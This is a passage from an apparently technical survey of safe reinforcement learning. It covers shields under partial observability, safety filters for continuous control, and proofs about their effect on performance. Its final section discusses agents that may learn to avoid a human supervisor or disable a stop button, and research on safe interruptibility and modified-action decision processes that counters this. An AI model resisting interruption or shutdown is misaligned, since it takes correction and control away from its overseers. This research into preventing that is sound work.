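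The unshielded agent took risks because it averaged the value of each move over the cells it might occupy, whereas the shield has to allow for the worst of them. In one maze episode, the agent estimated the value of moving south at 784 and west at 733. South was better from most of the possible cells but risked a collision from others. The agent went south twice and hit an obstacle, which carried a penalty of 1,000.

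In the maze, the shield also sped up learning. An agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield but reached the goal after about 47 steps with it, so the shielded agent found the reward far more often. Giving the agent the set of possible states as an extra input also helped, but less. In the preprint, an unshielded agent that received both this set and a list of the actions the shield would permit still did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the raw observation.

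The shield helped little in a world where the agent had to get past a faster robot. It seldom blocked an action there, and the actions it did block would rarely have led to a collision. Even with the shield, an agent moving at random reached the exit only 8 percent of the time. In the fuel world, the shield could also lower performance. When episodes were very short, an unshielded agent often reached the goal by taking the risk that it would run out of fuel, while the shielded one had to turn back to recharge and ran out of time.

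Carr and colleagues then tried removing the shield after 1,000 episodes, which would be useful if it were stricter than necessary. When they removed it suddenly, the agent committed 1,867 violations during the rest of training and 502 after training, compared with 1,023 after training for an agent that never had a shield. When they phased it out by applying it less often over time, the agent committed 27 violations during the rest of training and 5 after. Gradual removal lets the agent experience some penalties while the shield still prevents most of them. Carr and colleagues write in their abstract that agents remain safe after the shield is gone, but the agent still committed some violations even after gradual removal, and no proof covers an agent without its shield.

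The number of possible sets limits this method to small models. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the environment into overlapping parts, computes a shield for each, and permits an action only if every part's shield permits it. In a task where the agent must intercept a robot, a single shield for 9,690 states took 1,861 seconds to compute, and one for 49,235 states timed out. Computing the shield for 49,235 states in parts took 4,601 seconds.

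### Conformal shielding

A neural network that interprets sensor data may occasionally mistake almost any state for any other. A shield's set of possible states can therefore grow until no action is safe in all of them. The designer could leave out the unlikely states, but would then need to know how often the true state is one of them.

*Conformal prediction* answers this with labelled data, meaning images for which someone has recorded the true state. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, used it to shield an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway by camera. Suppose a network classifies the aircraft's position as left, centre or right, and gives a probability for each. The designer runs it on nine labelled images that it did not see in training and notes the probability it gave to the true position each time. Sorted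 from high to low, the results are

0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35, 0.10

If a tenth image comes from the same source, its result is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has an 80 percent chance of being among the top eight, which would make it at least 0.35, the eighth number in the list. So if the designer builds a set from every position that the network gives a probability of at least 0.35, the set contains the true position at least 80 percent of the time. For a new image with probabilities of 0.50 for left, 0.38 for centre and 0.12 for right, the set is {left, centre}. For 90 percent coverage, the cut-off drops to the ninth number, 0.10, and the set contains all three positions. Coverage of 95 percent would require at least 19 labelled images.

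The shield permits an action only if an ordinary shield would permit it in every state of the set. Suppose the ordinary shield permits only steering right when the aircraft is on the left, only steering left when it is on the right, and any action when it is in the centre. With 80 percent coverage, the aircraft may steer right. With 90 percent coverage, the set includes all three positions, no action is permitted in all of them, and the aircraft is *stuck*. It might then stop or alert a human operator, which is reasonable on a taxiway but would not be in the air.

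The coverage guarantee is an average over all images, so the network may fall short of it in a rare position. The guarantee also requires the labelled images and the images in use to be *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they come from the same source. The shield can break this condition, because it changes the agent's actions and so which positions the aircraft visits. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new labelled images with the shield running and repeating the procedure, but leave open whether this restores the guarantee.

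The paper proves a bound for a shield that sees the true state. If each permitted action has a risk of at most λ and the agent never gets stuck, the total risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.1, the bound is 88 percent over 20 steps. For the conformal shield, the paper leaves even the safety of a single step to future work. For the camera-guided aircraft, it provides only a guarantee about the set and tests of how well the shield performs.

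The tests used 5,500 images taken with a simulated wheeled robot in place of the aircraft, with 825 reserved for the conformal step. The researchers measured how often the network produced each set and used a program to calculate the probability of failure over up to 30 steps. The conformal shield generally made failure less likely than a shield that treated the network's best guess as the truth. With 95 percent coverage, it could also complete more runs. With 99 percent or more, the sets became so large that the aircraft was very likely to get stuck, and it completed fewer runs.

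### Interval shielding

The conformal shield uses only the current image, although earlier images and movements also indicate where the aircraft is. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses such history to update beliefs about the true state, and allows for uncertainty about how often the network is wrong.

The designer first counts the network's errors separately for each true state. These counts give a range for each error rate, just as counts give ranges for transition probabilities in the robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. If the network reads 10 of 100 images taken in 4D as 3D, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for that error rate runs from about 5 to 18 percent. The shield uses wider intervals so that all of them are likely to contain the true error rates at once.

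Because the error rates are intervals, many beliefs are consistent with the same history. The shield stores a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each state. Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with two states, which could be the drone's two cells. Suppose the probability that a hovering drone is in 3D lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor reports 3D with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 if the drone is there, and between 0.2 and 0.4 if it is in 4D. When the reading is 3D, the lowest possible probability that the drone is in 3D is

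0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the highest, from the opposite ends of the ranges, is about 0.87. An action is permitted if its lowest probability of being safe is at least β. The move east is safe only from 3D, so the shield permits it with β = 0.5 and blocks it with β = 0.6. A shield based on possible states would block it however small the chance of being in 4D.

As the number of states and steps grows, the exact set of possible beliefs soon becomes too complicated to compute. Scarbro and Mangal use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find bounds guaranteed to contain it. Bounds that are too wide can make the shield block a safe action, but never make it permit one that falls short of β.

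The resulting guarantee has two layers. With a chosen confidence in the data, such as 95 percent, the intervals contain the true error rates. If they do, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least

(βγ)ᴴ

Here β is the minimum probability that a permitted action is one an ordinary shield would allow in the true state, and γ is the minimum probability that such an action keeps the environment within a designated safe set. Even with γ = 1, a threshold of β = 0.95 guarantees only a 36 percent chance of staying safe for 20 steps. Raising that guarantee to 95 percent would require β above 0.997.

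Because the designer measures the error rates for each state separately, the guarantee still holds when the agent visits some states more often than it did during data collection. It does not hold if fog or a dirty lens pushes the error rates outside their intervals. The designer also has to know the exact transition probabilities.

### Comparing the three shields

| Shield | What the designer needs | What the proof covers |
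|---|---|---|
| Possible states | Every possible transition and sensor reading, without probabilities | No unsafe state, ever, if the starting set is winning |
| Conformal | Transition probabilities, and labelled images from the same source as those in use | The set contains the true state with a chosen probability |
| Interval | Transition probabilities, and labelled readings for each state | Safety for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ, if the intervals are correct |

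Scarbro and Mangal compared their shield with the other two in simulation. They also tested a simpler *single-belief* shield, which treats the estimated error rates as exact. The results below use the setting at which each shield had the fewest failures. The two taxiing tests use different perception data, so their figures are not comparable.

| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
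| Taxiing, perception data from earlier research | Possible states | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| | Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| | Interval | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Taxiing, simulated camera | Conformal | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| | Single belief | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| | Interval | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Maze with 50 states and 3 observations | Possible states | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| | Single belief | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
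| | Interval | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |

The shields with the fewest failures avoided failure mostly by stopping the agent. The proof applies only if the agent starts from a winning set. In the first taxiing test, the shield based on possible states had no winning set, so its 9 percent failure rate does not contradict the proof.

The interval shield failed less often than the single-belief shield in all three tests, but its advantage is uncertain. In the first taxiing test, which had 200 runs per setting, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the failure rates overlapped, at 20 to 32 percent for the interval shield and 29 to 43 percent for the single-belief shield. Raising the interval shield's threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 increased its failures from 25.5 to 34 percent, so chance may have affected which setting looked best. The single-belief shield is better if the operator cares more about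 finishing. At its best setting for that purpose, it completed 63 percent of runs and failed in 36 percent, while the interval shield completed no more than 53 percent. Scarbro and Mangal attribute the remaining failures largely to the camera readings, which often leave several positions plausible.

The interval shield is also much slower. In the taxiing task it took 83 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 9 microseconds for the single-belief shield, and it was impractical for tasks with 82 and 344 states. In the 82-state task, balancing a pole on a cart, the readings almost always identified the state. The single-belief shield and the one based on possible states each failed in 1.5 percent of runs of that task and never got stuck, so the interval shield would have had little room to improve on them.

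## Filters for continuous control and proofs of what they cost in performance

A drone on a grid has only a few moves, so a shield can check each one. A car can accelerate or brake by any amount within a range, and its position and speed also vary continuously, so no designer can list every case. A safety filter instead calculates which commands are safe in the current state. Like the safety game, most proofs about filters assume that the wrapper knows the true state.

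Consider a car that is 20 m from a wall and driving toward it at 10 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s², its engine can accelerate it just as fast, and it receives a new command every second. After one second with acceleration a, its distance d′ from the wall and its speed v′ are

d′ = 10 − a/2 and v′ = 10 + a

At full braking, a car with speed v needs v²/10 metres to stop. The command a is therefore safe if

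(10 + a)²/10 ≤ 10 − a/2

This holds for every acceleration from −5 to 0 and for none above 0. Coasting (a = 0) is barely safe, because a second later the car is 10 m from the wall, still moving at 10 m/s, and needs exactly 10 m to stop. In practice, a designer would add some margin.

### Projection to the nearest safe command

A *projection filter* executes the safe command closest to the one the agent chose. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write this as an optimisation problem. In simplified notation, it is

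φ(s, a) = argmin ‖a′ − a‖², over all commands a′ with c(s, a′) ≤ 0

The constraint c(s, a′) ≤ 0 means that a′ is safe in state s. For the car, this constraint is the inequality above. The filter leaves a command of −2 unchanged and changes both +1 and +4 to 0.

The car then behaves the same way, and the agent receives the same reward, whether the agent chose 0, +1 or +4. This is called *action aliasing*. The filter turns several unsafe actions into the same safe action, so the agent cannot tell them apart. If a command has several parts, such as acceleration and steering, the filter sends all unsafe commands on a line perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set to the same point on that boundary.

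Markgraf and colleagues assume that the set of safe commands is convex, meaning that every command on the straight line between two safe commands is also safe. If the set is not convex, there may be no single nearest safe command. For example, a car heading for a tree can safely steer left or right, but not halfway between. Designers therefore often allow only a convex part of the safe set, such as left turns, which excludes some safe commands.

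Projection requires a description of the safe commands. The stopping-distance formula provides one for the car, but most systems need a more general method.

### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* h gives each state a number that measures how much room for safety remains. It is zero or positive throughout a set of safe states and negative outside it. For systems that act in steps, Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*, give the condition

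h(s′) ≥ λ · h(s)

where s′ is the next state and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the margin that must remain after the step. The filter executes the nearest command that meets this condition.

In continuous time, the corresponding condition is dh/dt ≥ −α(h), which limits how fast the margin h may shrink. The function α is a *class-K function*, which *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) defines as continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero. Because α(h) decreases as h falls, the limit tightens as the system approaches the boundary, where h may not fall any further.

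A suitable barrier function for the car is h = d − v²/10, the distance that would remain after full braking. Initially, h is 10 m.

| λ | Margin required after one second | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 5 m | −2.2 m/s² |
| 0.9 | 9 m | −4.4 m/s² |
| 1 | 10 m | −5 m/s² |

With λ = 0, the car may use up its whole margin in one step, and the limit is the same as before. With λ = 1, it has to brake fully even though it has 10 m to spare.

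The obvious choice of h, the distance to the wall, would not work with λ = 0. An acceleration of +4 leaves the car 8 m from the wall, so h is still positive, but the car is travelling at 14 m/s and needs 19.6 m to stop. With a valid barrier function, every state with h ≥ 0 has at least one command that meets the condition. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* notes that such functions are often hard to find.

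### Predictive filters

A predictive filter avoids the need for a formula by simulating what would happen next. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) proposed a filter that switches between a learned policy and a backup policy, such as braking to a halt. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a state *recoverable* if the backup policy can bring the system safely to rest from there within N steps. The filter's rule is

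φ(s, a) = a if the next state is recoverable, and otherwise the backup command

The safety proof again uses induction. Suppose the present state is recoverable. A command that passes the check leads to another recoverable state, and the backup command leads to the next state of a plan that the filter has already verified. The system therefore always has a safe plan available. The proof requires the simulation to match reality, and Banerjee and colleagues assume a perfect model with no randomness.

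For the car, the filter permits coasting, because full braking a second later would still stop the car in time. It rejects +1, which would leave the car 9.5 m from the wall with a stopping distance of 12.1 m. The projection filter makes the same two decisions but replaces +1 with 0, while this filter replaces it with the backup command, −5. Like projection, it aliases +1 and +4, but the agent loses more speed each time than it would under projection.

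### RAMPS, a filter that learns its model

The RAMPS method of Ambadkar and colleagues combines all three mechanisms and learns the dynamics from data. Its model is linear:

z′ = Az + Ba + c + w

Here z is the state, or a longer list of features that a neural network computes from the state so that a linear model fits better. A, B and c are learned, and w is the model's error, with no component larger than ε. Flat faces bound the safe set, and each face has its own barrier function. The filter looks several steps ahead and requires, for each face and each step j on which the commands can affect it,

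h(predicted state after j steps) ≥ λʲ · h(present state) + Eⱼ

The term Eⱼ is the largest error that could build up over j steps. If the model could overstate the car's remaining margin by 1 m in one step, the highest safe acceleration would drop from 0 to about −0.4 m/s².

At each step, a solver finds a sequence of up to five commands that meets these conditions and whose first command is as close as possible to the agent's. The car or robot executes only the first command, then the solver starts again. Checking only one step ahead can fail because some commands take effect late. In a simple pendulum model, a push changes the speed in the first step and the angle only in the second, so a filter that checks the angle one step ahead cannot tell a good push from a bad one.

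Ambadkar and colleagues prove that the system stays safe as long as the prediction error never exceeds ε and the solver finds a solution at every step. In their experiments, the solver succeeded in more than 98 percent of steps, and a backup policy took over in the rest. They estimate ε from a sample of prediction errors, so each step has some probability δ of a larger error, and the system is guaranteed to stay safe for K steps with probability at least 1 − Kδ. If ε is the 99th percentile of the errors, as they recommend, δ is at least 0.01, and this bound reaches zero within 100 steps however large the sample. With 10,000 samples, their formula gives a δ of about 0.047, and the bound reaches zero within 22 steps.

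The main evidence for RAMPS is therefore its simulation results. The table below gives the average number of safety violations during training for two versions of RAMPS, both using the neural-network features, and for the best of three algorithms that enforce a cost limit. PPO (proximal policy optimization) learns only from recent experience, while SAC (soft actor-critic) also reuses older experience.

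| Task | Best cost-limit algorithm | RAMPS with PPO | RAMPS with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 91 | 53 | 25 |
| Hopper | 620 | 172 | 49 |
| Cheetah | 122 | 26 | 21 |
| Ant | 1,221 | 111 | 242 |
| Humanoid | 172 | 154 | 11 |

RAMPS reduced violations but never eliminated them. For the humanoid, whose state has 348 numbers, the version with PPO was hardly better than the best cost-limit algorithm. Ambadkar and colleagues attribute this to PPO's instability when the executed action differs from the chosen one. Without the error term, violations continued throughout training. The filter took less than half a millisecond per step.

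RAMPS with PPO committed 7 violations in the cheetah task instead of 26 when it used a cruder model that predicts directly from the state. But this model's errors were larger, so the filter corrected commands more drastically and the agent earned less reward.

### Do filters sacrifice performance?

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) write in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that many researchers think hard constraints inevitably interfere with learning and limit how good the final policy can be. They also describe chattering, in which a policy trained without regard to the filter keeps attempting unsafe actions and the filter repeatedly overrides them.

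Some experimental evidence supports this view. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extended predictive filtering to environments with random disturbances. Its filter kept the agent safe in every test, but in the hardest environment the probability of reaching the goal was about 20 percent lower than with the unfiltered policy. The unfiltered policy was often unsafe, so part of the loss may come from the safety requirement itself.

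Banerjee and colleagues found a clearer case of harm from the filter. In their hardest task, an agent must pass through openings in two rotating walls. The ordinary predictive filter pushed the agent back whenever it came too close to a wall, and most agents never got past the first opening. By the end of training, the average return was −0.9, and the filter intervened about 240 times per episode.

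Their alternative keeps the same test for recoverable states but chooses a better replacement. A planner searches for the sequence of actions that maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

while every state along the way remains recoverable. The rewards r cover the next n steps, and Q, which the agent learns, estimates the return after that. With n = 5, the average return rose to 13.0 and the interventions fell to 24 per episode. The agent also learns from the planner's choices.

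Banerjee and colleagues prove that, given unlimited search, the reward lost when the planner replaces actions shrinks at least as fast as γⁿ as the horizon n grows. With γ = 0.99, a five-step horizon reduces γⁿ by only 5 percent, so the experiment is better evidence than the bound. The planner took 0.4 seconds per decision on average, which is too slow for many robots, although the code was not optimised for speed.

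### The filtered decision process

Oh and colleagues reply that a filter need not reduce the performance of the final policy. They compare that policy with the best *safe* policy, not the best policy overall. In the first drone example, the short route had an expected return of 0.90 and the safe detour 0.86. Any method that rules out crashes has to give up that 0.04, so by their standard a filter reduces performance only if the expected return falls below 0.86.

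They start with the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, which they write as Ω\*. For the car, it contains every combination of distance and speed with v²/10 ≤ d. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in Ω\*. A *perfect filter* φ has two properties:

- φ(s, a) is always a safe action.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

This is the continuous counterpart of the shield from the safety game. Heck and colleagues' impossibility proof does not apply, because the permitted risk is zero.

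The *filtered decision process* is the environment as the agent experiences it through the filter. Its transition probabilities and rewards are

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

In the car's filtered process, an acceleration of +4 simply has the effect of coasting, like a pedal that stops responding near a wall.

The theorem has three parts:

1. *Safety.* Training never leaves Ω\*, whatever the learning algorithm does.
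2. *Convergence.* An algorithm that converges in ordinary decision processes with fixed rules and bounded rewards also converges in the filtered one.
3. *Optimality.* If a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered process, then the same policy run through the same filter comes within ε of the best safe policy in the original environment.

Safety follows by induction, as it did for shields. A fixed filter turns one ordinary decision process into another, so the algorithm's existing convergence proof still applies if its other conditions, such as sufficient exploration, also hold in the new process.

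For optimality, let V(s′) be the value of the next state. The best value the agent can obtain from state s in the filtered process is

max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E V(s′) ]

where E is the average over the possible next states. As a runs through all actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones: it never produces an unsafe action, and it leaves every safe one unchanged. The maximum is therefore the same as

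max over safe a of [ r(s, a) + γ · E V(s′) ]

which is the calculation for the best safe policy. For the car, the commands above 0 merely duplicate an option that the agent already had. Because γ is below 1, this equation has only one bounded solution, so the optimal values in both processes are equal.

The agent has to keep its filter after training. The actions 0 and +4 earn the same return in the filtered process, so an optimal policy there may choose +4, which would drive the car into the wall without the filter.

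The theorem also doesn't establish how long learning takes or whether a practical algorithm converges at all. The two filters that Banerjee and colleagues compared permit the same recoverable states, so by the same argument the best achievable return is the same with either. But the agent with the ordinary filter got stuck at −0.9, while the other reached 13.0, because the ordinary filter kept its agent from finding a good policy that was still available.

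### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their claim on a two-wheeled robot car in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated safety tasks. In the *Goal* task, the car has to reach a target without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square boundary. In the *Circle* task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a similar boundary.

Nobody can compute a perfect filter for these tasks, because the exact method works for up to about six continuous dimensions and the car's observations have 40 or 72. The researchers instead trained a neural network to estimate how safe each state is, together with a fallback policy that avoids failure. They built two filters from these. The *value-based* filter relies on the network's estimate. The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and permits the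 action only if the car can come to a stop safely.

Each method had five training runs. The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some because of errors in the network, but fewer than the two methods without a filter. Those were ordinary SAC, with episodes that ended at the first violation, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), an algorithm with a cost limit.

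Both filtered agents earned about as much reward as SAC in the Goal task. CPO earned less in the same number of steps but caught up with longer training. In the Circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned significantly more than all the others. An exploring agent that drives fast along the circle often crosses the boundary, and Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the agent from wasting experience there.

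These results show that a filter can improve performance, but they do not test the theorem directly, because the filters were not perfect and nobody knows the return of the best safe policy in these tasks. The violation counts also cover only the training of the task policies, which took 100,000 to 150,000 steps. They exclude the fallback policy's training, which took two million steps in the simulator. On a physical robot, someone would first have to obtain the filter without crashing.

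### When the filter is stricter than necessary

The optimality proof requires φ(s, a) to range over all safe actions as a varies, so it fails if the filter forbids some of them. The agent can still learn safely as long as the filter always permits at least one action, but it can converge to nothing better than the best policy the filter permits.

A filter can prevent the agent from earning any reward. If the car is rewarded only for stopping within 1 m of the wall, and the filter keeps it at least 2 m away, no amount of training will earn the reward. All the mechanisms above can be too strict in this way: a projection filter that uses only a convex part of the safe set, a barrier filter with a high λ, and a predictive filter whose backup policy brakes more gently than the car could. RAMPS with the cruder model lost reward for the same reason.

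Oh and colleagues therefore advise using the most permissive filter available. But a filter that is too permissive no longer guarantees safety, so a designer who is unsure of the model must risk making the filter either too permissive or too restrictive.

### The earlier lemmas of Hunt and colleagues

The core of this argument is older. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for agents with a finite number of actions. Their wrapper replaces an unsafe action with a safe one chosen at random, with equal probabilities. The wrapped environment therefore has the transition probabilities

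P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if a is safe, and otherwise the average of P(s′ | s, a′) over all safe actions a′

and they define the rewards in the same way. Two lemmas connect this environment to the original:

- Every safe policy has the same transition probabilities and expected rewards in both environments.
- For every policy in the wrapped environment, there is a safe policy in the original with the same transition probabilities and expected rewards.

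The second lemma relies on redistributing the probability of unsafe actions among the safe ones. Suppose the car can choose from −5, −2, 0, +1 and +4, and its policy picks 0 with probability 0.4 and +4 with probability 0.6. The wrapper divides the 0.6 equally among the three safe commands, −5, −2 and 0, so the corresponding safe policy picks 0 with probability 0.6 and −2 and −5 with probability 0.2 each. Together, the lemmas imply that an optimal policy in the wrapped environment earns exactly as much as the best safe policy in the original.

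"Safe" here means accepted by the safety check, which may be stricter than necessary. Oh and colleagues point out that earlier proofs of this kind did not identify the largest safe set, so they could not show that the agent matches the best of *all* safe policies. Their theorem does both and also covers continuous actions.

Hunt and colleagues chose random replacements because of action aliasing. They warn that if a wrapper always substitutes the same safe action, unsafe actions become "indistinguishable" from it, and the agent has no reason to avoid them. They argue that random replacements make the results of an unsafe choice more variable, so the agent will probably learn to avoid it. A simpler reason the agent would learn this is that the average safe action is usually worse than the best one. If coasting is best for the car, +4 now has a lower expected return than 0, because it results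 in braking two times in three. But +1 and +4 still have identical effects, so the agent cannot learn which is closer to being safe.

The researchers tested the wrapper in four simulated tasks in which both the agent and the safety check worked from images. Their safety proof assumes that the program locating obstacles is never wrong by more than a known distance. The wrapped agents took no unsafe actions, while unwrapped ones typically took 3,733 to 13,983 during training, depending on the task. Rewards were similar in three tasks. In the fourth, which involved following another car at a fixed distance, the wrapped agent earned 967, compared with 529 for the unwrapped one.

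### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

A projection filter can be part of the environment, as in the proofs above, or the last layer of the agent's own policy network. Markgraf and colleagues compared these two arrangements. In both, the agent's network proposes a command, the filter changes it if necessary, and the environment responds to the result, so the arrangements differ only in where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn.

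The optimal values are the same for a safeguarded policy and for a policy in the safeguarded environment because any return one can achieve, the other can too. A safeguarded policy can reproduce whatever commands are executed in the safeguarded environment. In the other direction, a safeguarded policy executes only safe commands, which a policy in the safeguarded environment can propose directly.

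They can still learn differently. Many algorithms for continuous control train two networks. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* estimates the action value Q. If the actor always gives the same command π(s) in the same state, training adjusts its parameters θ in the direction that increases Q. When the filter is part of the environment, the direction for a single state is

∂π/∂θ · ∂Q/∂a

The critic evaluates the *proposed* command a. Since 0, +1 and +4 all have the same effect on the car, a perfect critic gives them the same value, so the slope ∂Q/∂a is zero above 0. Suppose the best command is −2. An actor that proposes −1 improves because braking harder increases Q, but one that proposes +4 has no slope to follow, so it keeps proposing +4 and the car keeps coasting.

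When the filter is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only *executed* commands, and the direction has an extra factor for the filter:

∂π/∂θ · ∂φ/∂a · ∂Q/∂φ

The critic now has a useful slope at 0, since braking would be better than coasting. But a small change to a proposal of +4 doesn't change the executed command, so ∂φ/∂a is zero and none of that slope reaches the actor. When commands have several parts, the gradient loses only the component perpendicular to the boundary, so an actor whose acceleration is stuck could still learn to steer. At a corner of the safe set, where several constraints meet, the gradient is lost in more directions.

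Markgraf and colleagues argue that aliasing does more harm when the filter is inside the policy than when it is part of the environment. Inside the policy, the zero gradient follows exactly from the filter's formula. In the safeguarded environment, it depends on how well the critic has learned, and an imperfect critic may retain a slope that happens to lead the actor back to safe commands.

The difference disappears for some algorithms whose policies sample commands from a learned distribution. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), for example, learns the value of each state instead of each action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that its updates are identical in both arrangements if training starts from the same parameters.

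### Remedies for action aliasing

In a safeguarded environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each override:

w · ‖a − φ(s, a)‖²

With w = 0.5, the car's penalty is 0.5 for a proposal of +1 and 8 for a proposal of +4, so the agent can tell them apart. In principle, the penalty does not lower the best achievable return, because an agent that proposes 0 itself incurs none. But an agent that explores at random near the boundary does incur penalties, and may learn to stay further away than it needs to.

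Adding a penalty to the reward would not help a safeguarded policy, because the filter's zero slope would cancel the penalty's effect too. Earlier researchers instead added the squared distance to the actor's training objective. This *extra loss* pulls an unsafe proposal toward the boundary but no further, and it does not account for later overrides that the command may cause. Markgraf and colleagues propose a *penalty critic*, a separate network that estimates the total future penalty for a proposed command. Its slope reaches the actor without passing through the filter.

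They compared these remedies in simulations of a pendulum, a quadrotor, a robot navigating around obstacles, and a building with a battery and a heat pump. They used the TD3 algorithm for the actor that always gives the same command in the same state. Each result comes from seven training runs. The table gives the average return for each remedy with the best of four penalty weights. Values closer to zero are better.

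| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, extra loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, safeguarding the environment was clearly better than safeguarding the policy in three of the four tasks, as expected from the analysis of the gradients. Some training runs with a safeguarded policy never converged. Both remedies for safeguarded policies improved the average return in every task. The penalty critic did better where the best commands lay well inside the safe set, and the extra loss did better in navigation, where the shortest route runs close to the obstacles. Choosing the best weight after seeing the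 results makes all the remedies look somewhat better than they are.

The penalty in the safeguarded environment was less reliable. It lowered the return in the pendulum and building tasks at every weight tested. With a weight of 2, the pendulum's return fell to −45.5. In the building task, the same weight reduced overrides from 17 per episode to none but also lowered the return from −16.1 to −20.9. Few overrides are therefore not evidence that an agent has learned its task well.

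Aliasing also affected A2C. Its returns were identical in both arrangements, as expected from the proof. Without a remedy, it scored −177 on the pendulum, with 170 overrides per episode, and a penalty of weight 0.5 raised the return to −24.6. But in navigation, A2C did best without a remedy, scoring −19.5, and a penalty of weight 2 lowered the return to −56.1.

Safeguarding the policy took about 3.5 to 12.5 times as much computing time as safeguarding the environment, because the program must calculate how the filter responds to small changes in each command. Markgraf and colleagues consider the safeguarded environment without a penalty a strong starting point, especially where a good penalty weight is hard to find. They recommend the improved safeguarded policies where the extra return justifies the computing time.

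## How learning algorithms respond when their actions are overridden

When the filter is part of the environment, the agent learns what happens after an override and adjusts its policy accordingly. This is useful if the filter will always be there, but it can be harmful if the override comes from a human supervisor who occasionally stops the agent, because the agent may learn to avoid the supervisor or disable the stop button. Which of these happens depends largely on the learning algorithm.

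### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. If we ignore walking time, carrying boxes is worth 0.5 on average, so a robot that learns from these results will stay indoors. Shutting the robot down to protect it has therefore changed its task.

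Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in the environment. In simplified notation, the robot's actual behaviour is

θ · I(s) · π_stop(a | s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a | s)

Here π is the agent's own policy, π_stop is the policy that takes over, I(s) is the probability that state s calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, however often it is interrupted, it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if it were never interrupted again.

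The definition requires that the designer gave the agent the right reward, since an agent that disregards interruptions will pursue a bad reward as steadily as a good one. It also requires θ to stay below 1 during learning and approach 1 only gradually, because a supervisor who always steps in at the same point can keep the agent from discovering what lies beyond that point.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm for estimating action values, is safely interruptible, and that a similar algorithm, Sarsa, becomes so only after a small change. They also proved that a designer can build a safely interruptible version even of an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This is a counterexample to the argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward.

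### The modified-action decision process

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis from interruptions to every kind of override. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds one function to an ordinary MDP:

P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. It links the *chosen policy* π, which they call virtual, to the *executed policy*, which they call empirical. In the earlier post-shield example, the chosen policy gives the three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the executed policy gives them 0, 0.3 and 0.7.

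The function takes the whole policy as its input, so it can also describe a supervisor who checks what the agent would do in other states before letting it continue. It can also describe changes to the executed policy that aren't protective, such as those caused by a damaged motor or by errors from compressing the policy to fit on cheaper hardware.

### Four objectives and their update rules

The common ways of defining the best policy all lead to equally good policies in an ordinary MDP, but they can lead to different ones when actions are overridden.

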